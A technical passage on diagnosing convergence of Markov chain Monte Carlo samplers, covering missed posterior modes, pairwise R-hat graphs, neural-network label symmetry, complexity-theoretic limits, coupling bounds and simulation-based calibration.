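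Roy recommends basing final results on a single long run, which may eventually reach new modes. But the wait can be impractically long, as in the three-angle example when the middle angle is very improbable.

### Finding the modes does not give their weights

Even if the analyst runs enough chains to find every mode, the proportion of chains in each mode doesn't show how much probability the mode contains. A mode's probability is the integral of the posterior density over the whole mode, but the proportion of chains that end up there depends on where the chains started and which mode each starting point leads to.

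The share of chains that reach a mode can differ greatly from the mode's share of the probability. Suppose that chains start evenly across a range, and that 5 per cent of the range leads to a narrow mode and the rest to a broad one. If the average target density in the narrow part is 171 times that in the broad part, the narrow mode contains 90 per cent of the probability (0.05 × 171 = 8.55, against 0.95). Four chains would all miss it 81 per cent of the time, and they would agree about the remaining 10 per cent of the posterior. If 100 chains found both modes, about 95 of them would be in the less probable one.

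The height of a mode doesn't reliably indicate its probability. In Vats and Knudson's mixture, the two modes are equally probable, but the peak at 10 is twice as high as the peak at 0 because it is half as wide. In ten dimensions, a mode half as wide in every direction would need a peak 1,024 times as high to contain the same probability.

### Estimating the missing probability from the target density

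Draws from one mode contain no information about whether another exists, but the target density can reveal it if someone evaluates it in the right place. Roy and Anand Dixit used this fact in a diagnostic they published in 2017. It estimates the normalizing constant in two ways and measures the difference:

T = |ĉ − c*| / c*

The value c* comes from numerical integration. The program evaluates the target density on a grid covering the whole space and adds up the results, so every mode contributes if the grid is fine enough.

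The value ĉ comes from the chain. The program places a small bump of probability at each draw and adds the bumps together to get a smooth estimate p of the density of the draws. If the chain has explored the whole posterior, p is the target density u divided by the normalizing constant, so u/p equals that constant everywhere. The estimate is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and the posterior. Setting that divergence to zero and solving for the constant gives

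ĉ = exp(average of log(u/p) over draws from p)

If the chain is stuck in one mode, its draws are too concentrated there, which makes p too large and ĉ too small. In the three-angle example, a chain that never leaves 25° has p = 1 and u = 0.060 at that angle, so ĉ is 0.060. The sum of u over all three angles is 0.105. T is therefore 0.045/0.105, or 0.43, which equals the combined probability of the two angles the chain missed.

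Dixit and Roy suggest treating a value of T above 0.05 as a sign that the chain hasn't captured the posterior adequately. For one of the four trapped chains in Roy's example, T was 0.88, so about 88 per cent of the probability lay outside the mode the chain had explored, which none of the checks based only on the draws had detected.

The formula also responds to modes that have the wrong weights. For the pooled draws in the example with modes at −5 and +5, it gives 0 when two chains are in each mode, 0.12 when they split three to one, and 0.50 when all four are in the same mode. These values rise with the error in the pooled mean, whereas R-hat fell as the error rose. In the three-to-one case, T isn't the proportion of the posterior that the chains missed, since they found both modes.

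The grid limits the diagnostic to problems with few dimensions. With 100 points along each axis, it requires 10,000 evaluations in two dimensions, a million in three and 10²⁰ in ten. The smooth estimate of the density also becomes unreliable as dimensions are added. Roy says that the method cannot be used in high-dimensional problems, and judging from these counts, a simple grid seems practical for about three unknowns at most. With so few unknowns, the grid itself gives the posterior, so the diagnostic is mainly useful for testing a sampler on a small problem before using it on a larger one.

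*A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) uses a similar check. It calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the draws from a reference distribution on a grid, and warns that regions the sampler never visited contribute nothing to the sum. A missed mode still raises the divergence indirectly, because the draws are too dense in the regions the sampler did visit. Missing one of two equal modes gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, but missing a mode with 5 per cent of the probability gives only 0.05, which may be hard to distinguish from random error.

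Corenflos and Dau (2025), in *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, let chains interact and use the target density, without a grid, to calculate importance weights. These weights give upper bounds on the distance between the chains' distribution and the posterior, and the bounds shrink to zero as the chains converge. However, the bounds are asymptotic, and the weights can be calculated only at positions the chains have reached, so a finite set of chains could still miss a distant mode.

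### Separating several modes from poor mixing

R-hat can be high because each chain has thoroughly explored a different mode or because all the chains are moving badly. In the first case, the disagreement may reflect a real feature of the problem, whereas in the second the analyst needs a better sampler. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) distinguishes these cases by calculating R-hat for every pair of chains.

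One diagnostic draws each chain as a dot and joins two dots with a line if the R-hat for that pair is below a threshold, 1.05 by default. Dots that are connected, directly or through other dots, form a group. If the chains have settled in different modes, the graph shows several groups whose members agree with one another. If the chains are all mixing badly, most dots have no lines.

In the example with modes at −5 and +5, R-hat is about 1 for two chains in the same mode and about 5.9 for two chains in different modes. The graph therefore shows two linked pairs when each mode has two chains, and a group of three and an isolated dot when one mode has three chains and the other has one.

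An isolated dot is ambiguous. The chain may be the only one to have found a genuine mode, or it may have failed to mix. Gu and colleagues therefore require at least two chains in each mode, so M modes need at least 2M chains. Random starts usually require more. If n chains are equally likely to land in any of M modes, the expected number of isolated chains is

n × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ⁻¹

If each chain is equally likely to land in either of two modes, the probability that one mode gets exactly one chain is 0.5 with four chains and 0.06 with eight. If only 5 per cent of starts reach a mode, it takes 93 chains to have a 95 per cent chance of at least two visits to it, and 59 to have the same chance of at least one. But adding chains also makes it more likely that at least one will fail to mix. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, that probability is 63 per cent with 100 chains.

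Gu and colleagues tested the method in Stan with eight chains, each with 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 draws. They first tried three distributions with a single mode, and all the chains formed one group each time. They then tried several posteriors with two modes.

| Test | Ordinary R-hat | Chains in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal bell curves | 5.7 | 5 and 3 |
| Data from two lines with different intercepts | 41 | 4 and 4 |
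| Data from two lines with different slopes | 45 | 5 and 3 |
| Data from two lines with different slopes and intercepts | 26 | 6 and 2 |
| Model of a drug moving through the body | 8 to 18 | 5 and 3 |

The R-hat values are for the parameters that differed between the modes. In the three tests with lines, half of the 300 data points came from one line and half from the other, but the model fitted only one line. It allowed for extreme outliers, so it could fit either half of the data and treat the other half as outliers. The groups of chains recovered both lines. For example, when the true slopes were 1 and −1, the group averages were 0.96 and −0.95. In the line and drug tests, no pair of chains within a group had an R-hat above 1.016, which confirmed that the large overall values came from separate modes.

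The drug test used measurements of remifentanil, an opioid given during anaesthesia, from 65 people. The model divides the body into a central compartment and two outer ones, and the drug flows between the centre and each outer compartment at unknown rates. Swapping the labels of the outer compartments doesn't change the predicted concentration, so the posterior has two matching modes. In one group of chains, the flow rate into the first outer compartment averaged 0.014 per minute and the rate into the second averaged 0.213. In the other group, these values were reversed.

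This test also shows that the number of chains in a group doesn't measure the probability of the group's mode. The priors treat the two outer compartments identically, so each mode contains half the probability, yet the chains split five to three. Gu and colleagues warn against using group sizes as weights. They mention stacking as an alternative, which combines the groups using weights chosen for accurate prediction, but those weights needn't match the posterior probabilities either.

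The method can need many more chains than the theoretical minimum. For a distribution with three equal modes, the minimum is six, but the graph consistently showed the right number of groups only with 23 or more, based on ten repetitions at each number of chains. The result also depends on the threshold. When Gu and colleagues made the three modes slightly wider, some chains remained isolated unless the threshold was above 1.11.

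The graph uses only the draws, so it cannot show a mode that every chain has missed, whatever the threshold. A single group can mean that the posterior has one mode, that all the chains have moved freely among several modes, or that all of them are stuck in the same one. Gu and colleagues recommend starting the chains from widely spread points and adding more until the number of groups levels off. The chains are then more likely to have found the accessible modes, but the levelling off is weak evidence against a narrow one. If 1 per cent of starts reach a mode, 24 chains will all miss it 79 per cent of the time.

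### Searching for modes before sampling

An analyst can search for the modes first and then start chains at each of them, rather than rely on random starts to find them all. *Truncated Partial-Wave Analysis for η-photoproduction observables via Bayesian Statistics* (Kroenert, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2023) does this for experiments in which photons strike protons and produce eta mesons. Several quite different sets of parameter values fit such measurements almost equally well, and each set produces a mode in the posterior.

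They ran an optimization program from many starting points, removed duplicate solutions, and started ten chains at each remaining mode. After sampling, they grouped chains that had explored similar values and calculated R-hat for each group. Most groups reached the target of 1.01. At some energies, however, a group had a much higher R-hat because a small region of low probability separated two modes and only a few chains crossed it. At another energy, one group contained a single chain, so they had no other chain to compare it with.

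Kroenert and colleagues assume that the optimization found every mode. If it didn't, the R-hat values for the groups don't describe the whole posterior. Optimization takes much less computation than sampling, so it can try far more starting points, but it can still miss a narrow peak. The number of modes may also grow quickly. In a more detailed version of the model, they found 43 modes at a single energy and left the full analysis for later work, partly because it would have needed so many chains.

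Starting ten chains at every peak also fixes the proportions in advance, so the analyst still has to find the weights another way. Kroenert and colleagues treat modes with a higher target density as more probable. This is reasonable when the modes have similar widths but can be wrong when they don't.

### Modes that differ only in their labels

Missing one of the two modes in the drug model doesn't affect the predicted concentration. The modes describe the same drug behaviour with the labels of the two outer compartments exchanged, so either one gives the right distribution for any quantity that doesn't depend on the labels. R-hat is high for the flow rates and close to 1 for quantities such as the volume of the central compartment. An analyst can remove the duplication by requiring, for example, that the flow into the first outer compartment be the slower of the two.

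Neural networks have far more of these duplicates. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are the unknowns, and a sampler draws them from their posterior. An amortized network, by contrast, has fixed weights after training and outputs a posterior for other unknowns.

A small network computes 3 tanh(2x) + tanh(5x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function and each term comes from one hidden unit. Swapping the two units changes the order of the terms but not their sum. Suppose the first unit's input weight is about 2 in two chains and about 5 in the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each chain. The two groups are ten standard deviations apart, as in the example with modes at −5 and +5, so R-hat for that weight is again about 5.4. If the chains differ only in the order of the units, R-hat for the network's prediction is close to 1.

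A layer of 16 units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, note that even small networks can easily have more than 10²⁰⁰ equivalent modes. No set of chains could visit them all, but making predictions doesn't require it.

R-hat can therefore indicate convergence for a network's predictions but not for all its weights. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on two networks, one that classified images and one that classified film reviews as positive or negative. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on the images and 98 per cent on the reviews. It was also low for most of the weights, but for some it was so high that the chains were clearly sampling different distributions of weights.

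These results suggest that the chains largely agreed on the networks' predictions but not on the weights. However, 1.1 is a loose threshold, and 9 per cent of the image predictions didn't meet even that.

Two modes can also agree on predictions without being duplicates. In the example of the thrown ball, chains stuck at 25° and 65° both predict a distance of about 13 metres, so R-hat for the distance would be close to 1. But the throw at 65° rises more than four times as high, so anyone who checked convergence using only the distance could get the wrong answer about whether the ball would clear a wall. In Kroenert and colleagues' analysis, the modes likewise reproduce the existing measurements almost identically but can predict different results for experiments not yet done. The researchers use these differences to suggest which new measurements would be most informative.

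For neural networks, some of the disagreement between chains is also real. Sommer and colleagues ran up to 12 chains on small networks and calculated R-hat for how well each draw predicted held-out data. R-hat was often well above 1.1 when they measured this by the probability the network gave to the correct answers, and usually closer to 1.1 when they used the size of the prediction errors. Relabeling can't explain either result, because relabeled networks make identical predictions.

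Sommer and colleagues conclude that R-hat is unsuitable for these networks because it rises when chains find different modes. They propose dividing each chain into four parts and checking whether those parts agree, without comparing the chains to one another. They also found that the networks' uncertainty estimates went from overconfident to nearly correct as more chains were combined.

This is good evidence that the combined chains can make useful predictions. But a chain that has settled in one mode passes the proposed check even if it has not found the others. If the aim is the exact posterior of the stated model, differences between the chains' predictions still indicate inference error, because chains that had each fully explored the posterior would all give the same distribution of predictions.

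Averaging R-hat over all the weights can also make a network appear to have converged when one of its layers has not. In Sommer and colleagues' networks, the first layer had clearly separate modes, while the weights in deeper layers varied widely within each chain. This variation increases the denominator of R-hat and brings it closer to 1. The many low values from the deeper layers can therefore hide the high values from the first layer.

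## Why no general test can certify that a chain has converged

R-hat, effective sample size and Geweke's test each reduce a set of chains to a few numbers, so the chains can be wrong in a way that leaves those numbers unchanged. Matsui Smola proved that no finite list of such checks rules this out, even if every check were free of random error.

Suppose a posterior gives the values 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and an analyst checks only the mean. A chain that gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also has a mean of 2, so it passes. Checking the variance would expose this chain, but with a fourth possible value, another wrong distribution would match both the mean and the variance. In general, m checks impose m + 1 conditions, because the probabilities must also sum to one. The probabilities of m + 2 regions can therefore always be changed in at least one way that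 no check detects.

Matsui Smola then constructs a chain that either stays where it is or jumps to an exact draw from the posterior. If it starts from the wrong distribution, it passes every check at every step, although some error always remains. The proof shows only that passing the checks can't rule out error. The undetected error may be small, because this chain can converge quickly.

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, showed that under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no program can reliably and quickly decide whether a chain has converged. This holds even if the program can read the sampler's code and do more than compute a fixed list of numbers.

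### Convergence as a decision problem

The program receives the chain's transition rule as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logical operations that takes the current state and some random bits and outputs the next state. The program also receives a starting state, a time t and a later time t_max by which the chain is guaranteed to mix from any start.

Bhatnagar and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For some margin δ and some factor c of at least 1, the program must answer:

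- "yes" if the chain is within 1/4 − δ of its limit at time t
- "no" if it is still more than 1/4 + δ away at time ct

In all other cases, the program may give either answer. For example, with δ = 1/8, t = 1,000 and c = 10, it must distinguish a chain within 0.125 of its limit after 1,000 steps from one still more than 0.375 away after 10,000. It must also run in polynomial time, meaning at most a fixed power of the size of the code and of the two times.

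Bhatnagar and colleagues proved three results about versions of this problem.

| Starting point | Promise that the chain mixes by t_max | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Yes | SZK-hard |
| Any | Yes | coNP-hard |
| Any | No | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. The first two results require t_max to be large enough compared with ct. With δ = 1/8, the first holds when ct is below about 7 per cent of t_max.

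SZK (statistical zero knowledge) is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a checker that the answer is "yes" while revealing almost nothing else. For example, the checker can secretly choose one of two samplers, show the prover a draw from it, and ask which sampler produced the draw. The prover is always right if the samplers never produce the same output, but only half the time if they have the same distribution. A long series of correct answers therefore shows that the samplers differ, but reveals nothing more because the checker already knew which sampler it chose each time.

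The class coNP contains problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. One example is deciding whether a logical formula is false for every setting of its variables, since one setting that makes it true proves the answer is "no". PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes both other classes.

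Researchers believe no polynomial-time method solves every problem in any of these classes, but nobody has proved it. For SZK and coNP, the belief would be false if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time, is false. The new algorithm isn't polynomial, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains. The hardness results therefore still stand, though they don't imply that a convergence test must take exponential time.

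### From comparing samplers to testing convergence

The proof of the first result starts from a 1997 theorem by Amit Sahai and Salil Vadhan. They showed that it is SZK-hard to tell whether two sampling circuits, which turn random bits into strings, have similar or very different output distributions. Bhatnagar and colleagues convert this question into one about convergence.

Call the circuits A and B. The chain's state consists of a string and a counter that runs from 1 to m. At each step, the chain replaces the string with a draw from A if the counter is 1, replaces it with a draw from B if the counter is 2, and otherwise keeps it. It then picks a new counter value at random. The counter starts at 1, so after one step the string is a draw from A. In the long run, the string is equally likely to have come from A or B. After t steps, the chain's distance from its limit is

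½ × ((m − 2)/m)ᵗ⁻¹ × (distance between A and B)

If A and B have the same distribution, the chain has converged after one step. If their outputs never overlap and m is 1,000, the distance is 0.5 after one step and still about 0.27 after 300. A program that could distinguish fast from slow convergence in these two cases could therefore determine whether A and B have the same distribution.

Looking at draws from the circuits may not help. Suppose that A and B each draw uniformly from half of all 100-bit strings, either the same half or opposite halves. Even if they use the same half, a billion draws from each have only about a one in 600 billion chance of sharing a string. The program would have to find a pattern that separates the halves, and a complicated circuit can make that pattern hard to find.

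In this example, it is hard to tell whether the draws after one step are already very close to the chain's limit, although anyone can get draws that close by running the chain for several thousand steps. An analyst who can run the chain well past t_max doesn't need to know whether the first draws were good. The result matters when t_max is too long to be practical, and Bhatnagar and colleagues note that proven bounds on mixing times often are.

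The proof for an arbitrary start builds a chain from a logical formula. The chain moves among all the settings of the formula's n variables by changing one variable at a time, but it tends to stay for a long time at any setting that makes the formula true. If no such setting exists, the chain mixes in roughly n log n steps. If one exists, a chain that starts there takes much longer, so predicting the mixing time requires finding out whether the formula can be true. But if only a few settings make the formula true, they contain a negligible share of the probability, and a chain that starts elsewhere will probably never visit them. So the guarantee that this theorem rules out, which covers every start, is stronger than many analysts need.

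Without the promise, the mixing time may be exponentially long. In that proof, the chain's states are the possible memory contents of a computer program. If the program rejects its input, the states fall into separate groups, and the chain can move between two of them only by one extremely improbable step. These groups resemble the separate modes of a posterior, but finding out whether they exist requires working out whether the program rejects its input.

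### What the hardness results leave open

These theorems concern worst cases. If the complexity assumptions hold, every fast program fails on some chains, but those chains may rarely arise from the posteriors that people actually sample. The theorems also apply only to programs that must always return a correct answer. They don't rule out a program that sometimes returns "don't know", or a check such as R-hat that detects many failures without certifying convergence.

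For some families of chains, mathematicians have proved how long mixing takes. Bhatnagar and colleagues cite results for log-concave densities, which have a single mode, and for certain problems in counting and physics. Roy notes that such an analysis of a particular chain can give a rigorous rule for when to stop. But most practical applications have no useful bound. In an example from Bhatnagar and colleagues, a chain has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and nobody may know whether it mixes in 1,000 steps or 2⁵⁰.

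### Why the limit also applies to networks

For a fixed dataset, an amortized network that turns random noise into draws is a sampling circuit. Sahai and Vadhan's theorem therefore covers the task of comparing such a network with a reference sampler, though Bhatnagar and colleagues don't discuss neural networks. If SZK contains problems that no polynomial-time method can solve, then no such method can always tell whether the two distributions are close or far apart.

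This argument assumes that the network and the reference sampler use finite-precision numbers, as they do on any real computer, and that both produce draws in polynomial time. It also assumes that the program must work for every possible network. Since layers of simple units can carry out logical operations, somebody could choose a network's weights to reproduce any circuit, including the hard ones. Training may never produce such a network, just as nobody would use the chain with the counter to sample a real posterior.

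The argument also assumes that the program can't compute the probability of each draw. A normalizing flow provides its density q, and if the exact posterior density p were available too, the distance between them could be estimated by averaging max(0, 1 − p/q) over the network's draws. With 10,000 draws, the estimate would usually be within 0.01 of the true distance. But p can't be computed exactly because its normalizing constant is unknown. For a chain after t steps, even the density of its draws is usually unavailable, because computing it means adding up the probabilities of all the paths the chain could have taken. The hardness results therefore give samplers no general advantage over networks.

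### Bounds from pairs of chains that meet

An analyst can bound the error numerically by supplying more than the draws from ordinary chains. Matsui Smola derives a bound that can hold throughout a run, but it requires a limit on how far the starting distribution was from the posterior. Passing checks can't confirm that limit.

Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, instead run chains in pairs. Both chains draw their starting points from the same distribution, but the first runs alone for L steps before the second starts. The program then moves them together, using shared random numbers that make them likely to land on exactly the same point. Each chain still follows the sampler's usual rule when considered on its own, and once the two meet, they stay together. If the first chain has taken M steps when they meet, its total variation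 distance from the posterior after t steps satisfies

distance ≤ average of max(0, ⌈(M − L − t)/L⌉)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The bound works because the distributions at times t and t + L can't differ by more than the probability that the pair has not yet met by then. Adding the differences between t and t + L, between t + L and t + 2L, and so on covers the whole distance to the limit.

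For example, suppose L is 100 and four pairs meet at steps 150, 180, 260 and 420. At t = 200, the first three contribute 0 and the last contributes 2, so the estimated bound is 0.5. At t = 100, the estimate is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

Longer lags give tighter bounds because the sum has fewer terms. Biswas and colleagues tested a Metropolis-Hastings sampler that started at 10 and targeted a standard normal distribution. With 10,000 pairs and a lag of 150, the bound was close to the true distance.

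The method requires a rule for moving two chains jointly so that they can meet exactly. Researchers have developed such rules for several common samplers, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The theorem also requires that the sampler eventually converge to the posterior and that very long meeting times be sufficiently rare.

Separate modes can make the estimated bound much too low. Biswas and colleagues tested an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −4 and 4, with starting points near 10. With a lag of 1 and 1,000 pairs of chains, every pair met quickly in the mode nearer the start, so the estimate did not reflect the other mode. When they ran 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, a few chains crossed to the other mode before meeting their partners, and their long meeting times greatly increased the estimate. The inequality was correct, but its right-hand side is an average over all possible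 runs, and the 1,000 runs included none of the rare ones with long meeting times.

With a lag of 18,000, the three experiments gave almost the same bound. The first chain has time to reach either mode during that head start, so many pairs begin in different modes. The bound then levelled off for a long period, correctly showing that the chains had found one mode but not yet both. Choosing a long enough lag requires some idea of how long a chain takes to cross between modes, and if the modes are far enough apart, no practical lag will be long enough.

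The bounds can still help analysts choose between samplers. Biswas and colleagues compared two samplers on a 32 × 32 Ising model, a physics model in which neighboring sites on a grid tend to have the same sign. The bound levelled off for a sampler that updated one site at a time, but fell much faster for parallel tempering, which also runs chains on flatter versions of the distribution and swaps their states.

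### Bounds from simulated data

Bidirectional Monte Carlo starts some runs from an exact posterior draw, which avoids the need for a chain to find every mode. Such a draw is available whenever the data are simulated. For example, if a program picks a throwing angle from the prior and then simulates the distance, that angle is an exact draw from the posterior given that distance.

*Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) uses the method to bound the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. This divergence is large if the approximation misses part of the posterior or puts probability where the posterior has little.

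The simplest version uses the prior as the approximation. In the three-angle example, a forward run draws an angle from the prior and records its log-likelihood, which averages −3.107. A reverse run does the same with an exact draw from the posterior, and the average is −1.752. The true normalizing constant is 0.105, and its logarithm, −2.254, lies between the two averages. The gap between the averages, 1.355, equals the Jeffreys divergence between the prior and the posterior.

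The full method gets closer to the posterior by moving each draw through a series of intermediate distributions with MCMC steps. Forward runs go from the prior to the posterior, and reverse runs go the other way. On average, the gap between their estimates is at least the Jeffreys divergence between the forward runs' final draws and the posterior.

Grosse and colleagues measured how tight this bound is on 7 × 7 grids, where they could compute the true divergence. With 1,000 intermediate distributions, they found:

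| Distribution | True divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with easy movement between states | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Random, broken into separate modes | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Four modes separated by a deep barrier | 1.09 | 1.18 |

The bound was loosest where the sampler worked well and fairly accurate where separate modes caused large errors. Reverse runs start in each mode in proportion to its probability, so they include modes that forward runs rarely reach. But each simulated dataset supplies only one exact draw. If a mode contains 5 per cent of the probability, 19 out of 20 reverse runs start elsewhere, so an analyst needs many simulated datasets to detect that the sampler misses that mode.

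The method applies directly to annealed importance sampling, which Grosse and colleagues used, and to sequential Monte Carlo, but not to ordinary MCMC. The bound is rigorous only for simulated data. For a real dataset, Grosse and colleagues suggest estimating the model's hyperparameters from it, simulating data with those hyperparameters, and checking that forward runs behave similarly on both datasets. They describe this check as heuristic, and it could fail if the real posterior has separate modes that the simulated ones lack.

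The same calculation works for an amortized network if both its density and the target density are computable. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) lists Grosse and colleagues' method among those that use simulated datasets to measure how far an approximation is from the posterior. The program records the logarithm of the ratio of the target density to the network's density, once for a draw from the network and once for the true parameter. The average gap between the two values is the Jeffreys divergence, and the unknown normalizing constant cancels. For 13-metre throws, a network that put 98 per cent of its probability on 25° and 1 per cent on each of the other angles would have an average gap of about 1.63, while a perfect network would have a gap of zero.

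## Simulation-based calibration and what passing it shows

Bidirectional Monte Carlo relies on the fact that the parameter used to simulate a dataset is an exact draw from the posterior for that dataset. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) relies on the same fact but doesn't use the target density or the density of the approximation. It needs only draws, so it can test MCMC, an amortized network or any other method that produces them.

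*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gave the method its present form. It corrected a 2006 test by Cook, Gelman and Rubin that could indicate serious problems in a correct analysis. That test treated the proportion of draws below the true value as continuous, although L draws allow only L + 1 different proportions.

### Ranking the true value among the draws

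SBC repeats four steps many times:

1. Draw a parameter value θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset x from the model, using θ̃.
3. Run the inference method on x to get L posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below θ̃. This count is the rank of the true value, and it lies between 0 and L.

For the thrown ball, the program might draw an angle of 32° and simulate a distance of 14.1 metres. If the inference method returns 99 draws of the angle given that distance, and 40 of them are below 32°, the rank is 40. The program does this for hundreds or thousands of simulated throws and plots a histogram of the ranks. If the inference is exact, every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so the histogram is flat apart from random variation.

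We learn little from one simulation, because the true angle can by chance fall far out in the tail of an exact posterior, and it will nearly always fall well inside a posterior that is ten times too wide. Talts and colleagues therefore judge a method by the ranks from all the simulations together.

### Why exact inference gives uniform ranks

The probability of drawing θ̃ from the prior and then simulating x is p(θ̃) p(x | θ̃). By Bayes' rule,

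p(θ̃) p(x | θ̃) = p(x) p(θ̃ | x)

The right-hand side describes the same pair in the opposite order, drawing the dataset first and then the parameter from its exact posterior. So for any given x, θ̃ is a draw from p(θ | x). If the inference is exact, the L computed draws are independent draws from p(θ | x) too. Together with θ̃, they are L + 1 independent values from one distribution, so θ̃ is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on, and each rank has probability 1/(L + 1). This holds for every dataset, so it also holds when the ranks from many datasets go into one histogram.

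Talts and colleagues reach the same result by a calculation that also helps in reading the histogram. Let u be the probability that the computed posterior puts below θ̃. Each of the L draws falls below θ̃ with probability u, so the rank has a binomial distribution. If the inference is exact, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and averaging over it gives

P(rank = r) = ∫₀¹ [L! / (r! (L − r)!)] uʳ (1 − u)ᴸ⁻ʳ du = 1/(L + 1)

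When the inference is wrong, some values of u are usually more common than others, and the histogram of ranks roughly follows the distribution of u.

The proof works for any single number computed from the parameters and the data, which Modrák and colleagues call a test quantity. In the steps above, the test quantity is the angle. If several draws tie with the true value, Modrák and colleagues pick its rank at random from the tied positions, which extends SBC to discrete unknowns.

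### Reading the histogram

The shape of the histogram indicates what kind of error the method makes. The table below gives the percentage of true values whose ranks fall in the lowest and highest twentieths of the possible ranks, when the exact posteriors are normal and the computed ones have the wrong width or position.

| Computed posterior | Lowest 5% of ranks | Highest 5% of ranks | Shape of histogram |
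|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 | 5 | Flat |
| Half the right width | 20.5 | 20.5 | ∪ |
| Twice the right width | 0.05 | 0.05 | ∩ |
| Too high by half a standard deviation | 12.6 | 1.6 | Slopes down |

An overconfident method produces posteriors that are too narrow. The true value then often lies above or below nearly all the draws, so the ranks pile up at both ends. If the posteriors are half the right width, their 90 per cent intervals contain the true value only 59 per cent of the time. An underconfident method spreads its draws too widely, so the true value usually ranks near the middle. If the draws are too high, most of them lie above the true value, so low ranks are too common.

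Random variation can hide these shapes. Talts and colleagues suggest grouping the ranks so that each bar of the histogram contains about 20 simulations. With 1,000 simulations and 50 bars, a count between 10 and 32 in any one bar gives little reason for suspicion.

Small errors therefore take many simulations to detect. *Limits of SBC*, a tutorial for the SBC R package, simulates data with slightly heavier tails than the fitted model assumes. Ten simulations showed no sign of the mismatch, 100 gave a weak hint, and 200 were still only somewhat conclusive. Another tutorial, *Simulation-based calibration checking in model development workflow* (Modrák, 2022), found no obvious problem after eight usable simulations, but those results were also consistent with a nominal 90 per cent interval that contained the true value anywhere from 40 to 93 per cent of the time.

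A plot of the cumulative share of ranks can show errors that are not visible in the histogram. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation called INLA on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. After 1,000 simulations, every bar of the histogram was within the expected range, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks.

MCMC needs an extra step because successive draws tend to cluster. The true value often falls outside the cluster, so the histogram can have spikes at its ends even when the chain has the right long-run distribution. Talts and colleagues remove most of this effect by thinning the draws. If 2,000 draws have an effective sample size of 100, they keep every twentieth.

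They also applied SBC to the eight-schools model. In the original version, Stan's draws of τ, the spread between schools, tended to be larger than the true values, as expected when chains rarely enter the neck of the funnel. After thinning, the draws from the rewritten version showed no sign of bias.

*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses such simulations to adjust the posterior intervals until they are roughly calibrated.

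### Catching a missing mode

SBC can detect a missing mode when R-hat does not, because the true values come from the prior and so fall in every mode in the right proportion.

Suppose an unknown θ has an absolute value between 2 and 10 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. An observer measures θ² with a little noise. A measurement near 9 means θ is close to 3 or −3, and the data favour neither sign, so the posterior has two equal modes. A sampler starts all its chains from one randomly chosen point and never crosses between the modes. It perfectly explores the mode where it starts, so R-hat is close to 1 on every dataset.

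With 99 independent draws, there are four equally common cases.

| True value | Draws | Share of simulations | Rank of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 25% | Uniform from 0 to 99 |
| Negative | Negative | 25% | Uniform from 0 to 99 |
| Positive | Negative | 25% | 99 |
| Negative | Positive | 25% | 0 |

The signs match half the time, and every rank is then equally likely, so each gets 0.5 per cent of all simulations. When the signs differ, the true value is either below or above every draw. Ranks 0 and 99 therefore get 25.5 per cent each instead of 1 per cent, and the other 98 ranks stay at 0.5 per cent.

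Ten simulations would usually be enough to expose this fault. The faulty sampler gives at least three extreme ranks out of ten about 95 per cent of the time, while an exact sampler does so less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

An analyst who ranked the likelihood instead of θ would not detect the error, however many simulations they ran. The likelihood depends only on θ², which has the same distribution in both modes, so the draws are exactly right for any quantity that doesn't depend on the sign of θ.

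R-hat does better if four chains start independently, because they then end up in different modes seven times out of eight. An analyst might discard the runs it flags and keep the rest. Modrák notes that discarding simulations doesn't invalidate SBC as long as the decision depends on the data and not on the true parameter, although the result then applies only to the kinds of data that remain. In this example, every remaining run has all four chains in the same mode, and the ranks follow the same pattern, with 25.5 per cent at each end, so SBC would show that the runs R-hat passed were wrong.

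Repeating the inference on many datasets also gives R-hat more chances to reveal a problem. Modrák built a model for counts of droppings from two subspecies of an animal, with an unknown average count for each subspecies and an unknown mixing proportion. On the first dataset after he fixed an earlier bug, the true values had unremarkable ranks of 196, 359 and 158 out of a possible 399, but R-hat was 2.1. Six of ten further simulations had an R-hat above 1.01. Plots of the draws showed two modes because the subspecies labels could be swapped, and he removed one mode by requiring the averages to be in increasing order.

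### What ranking the parameters misses

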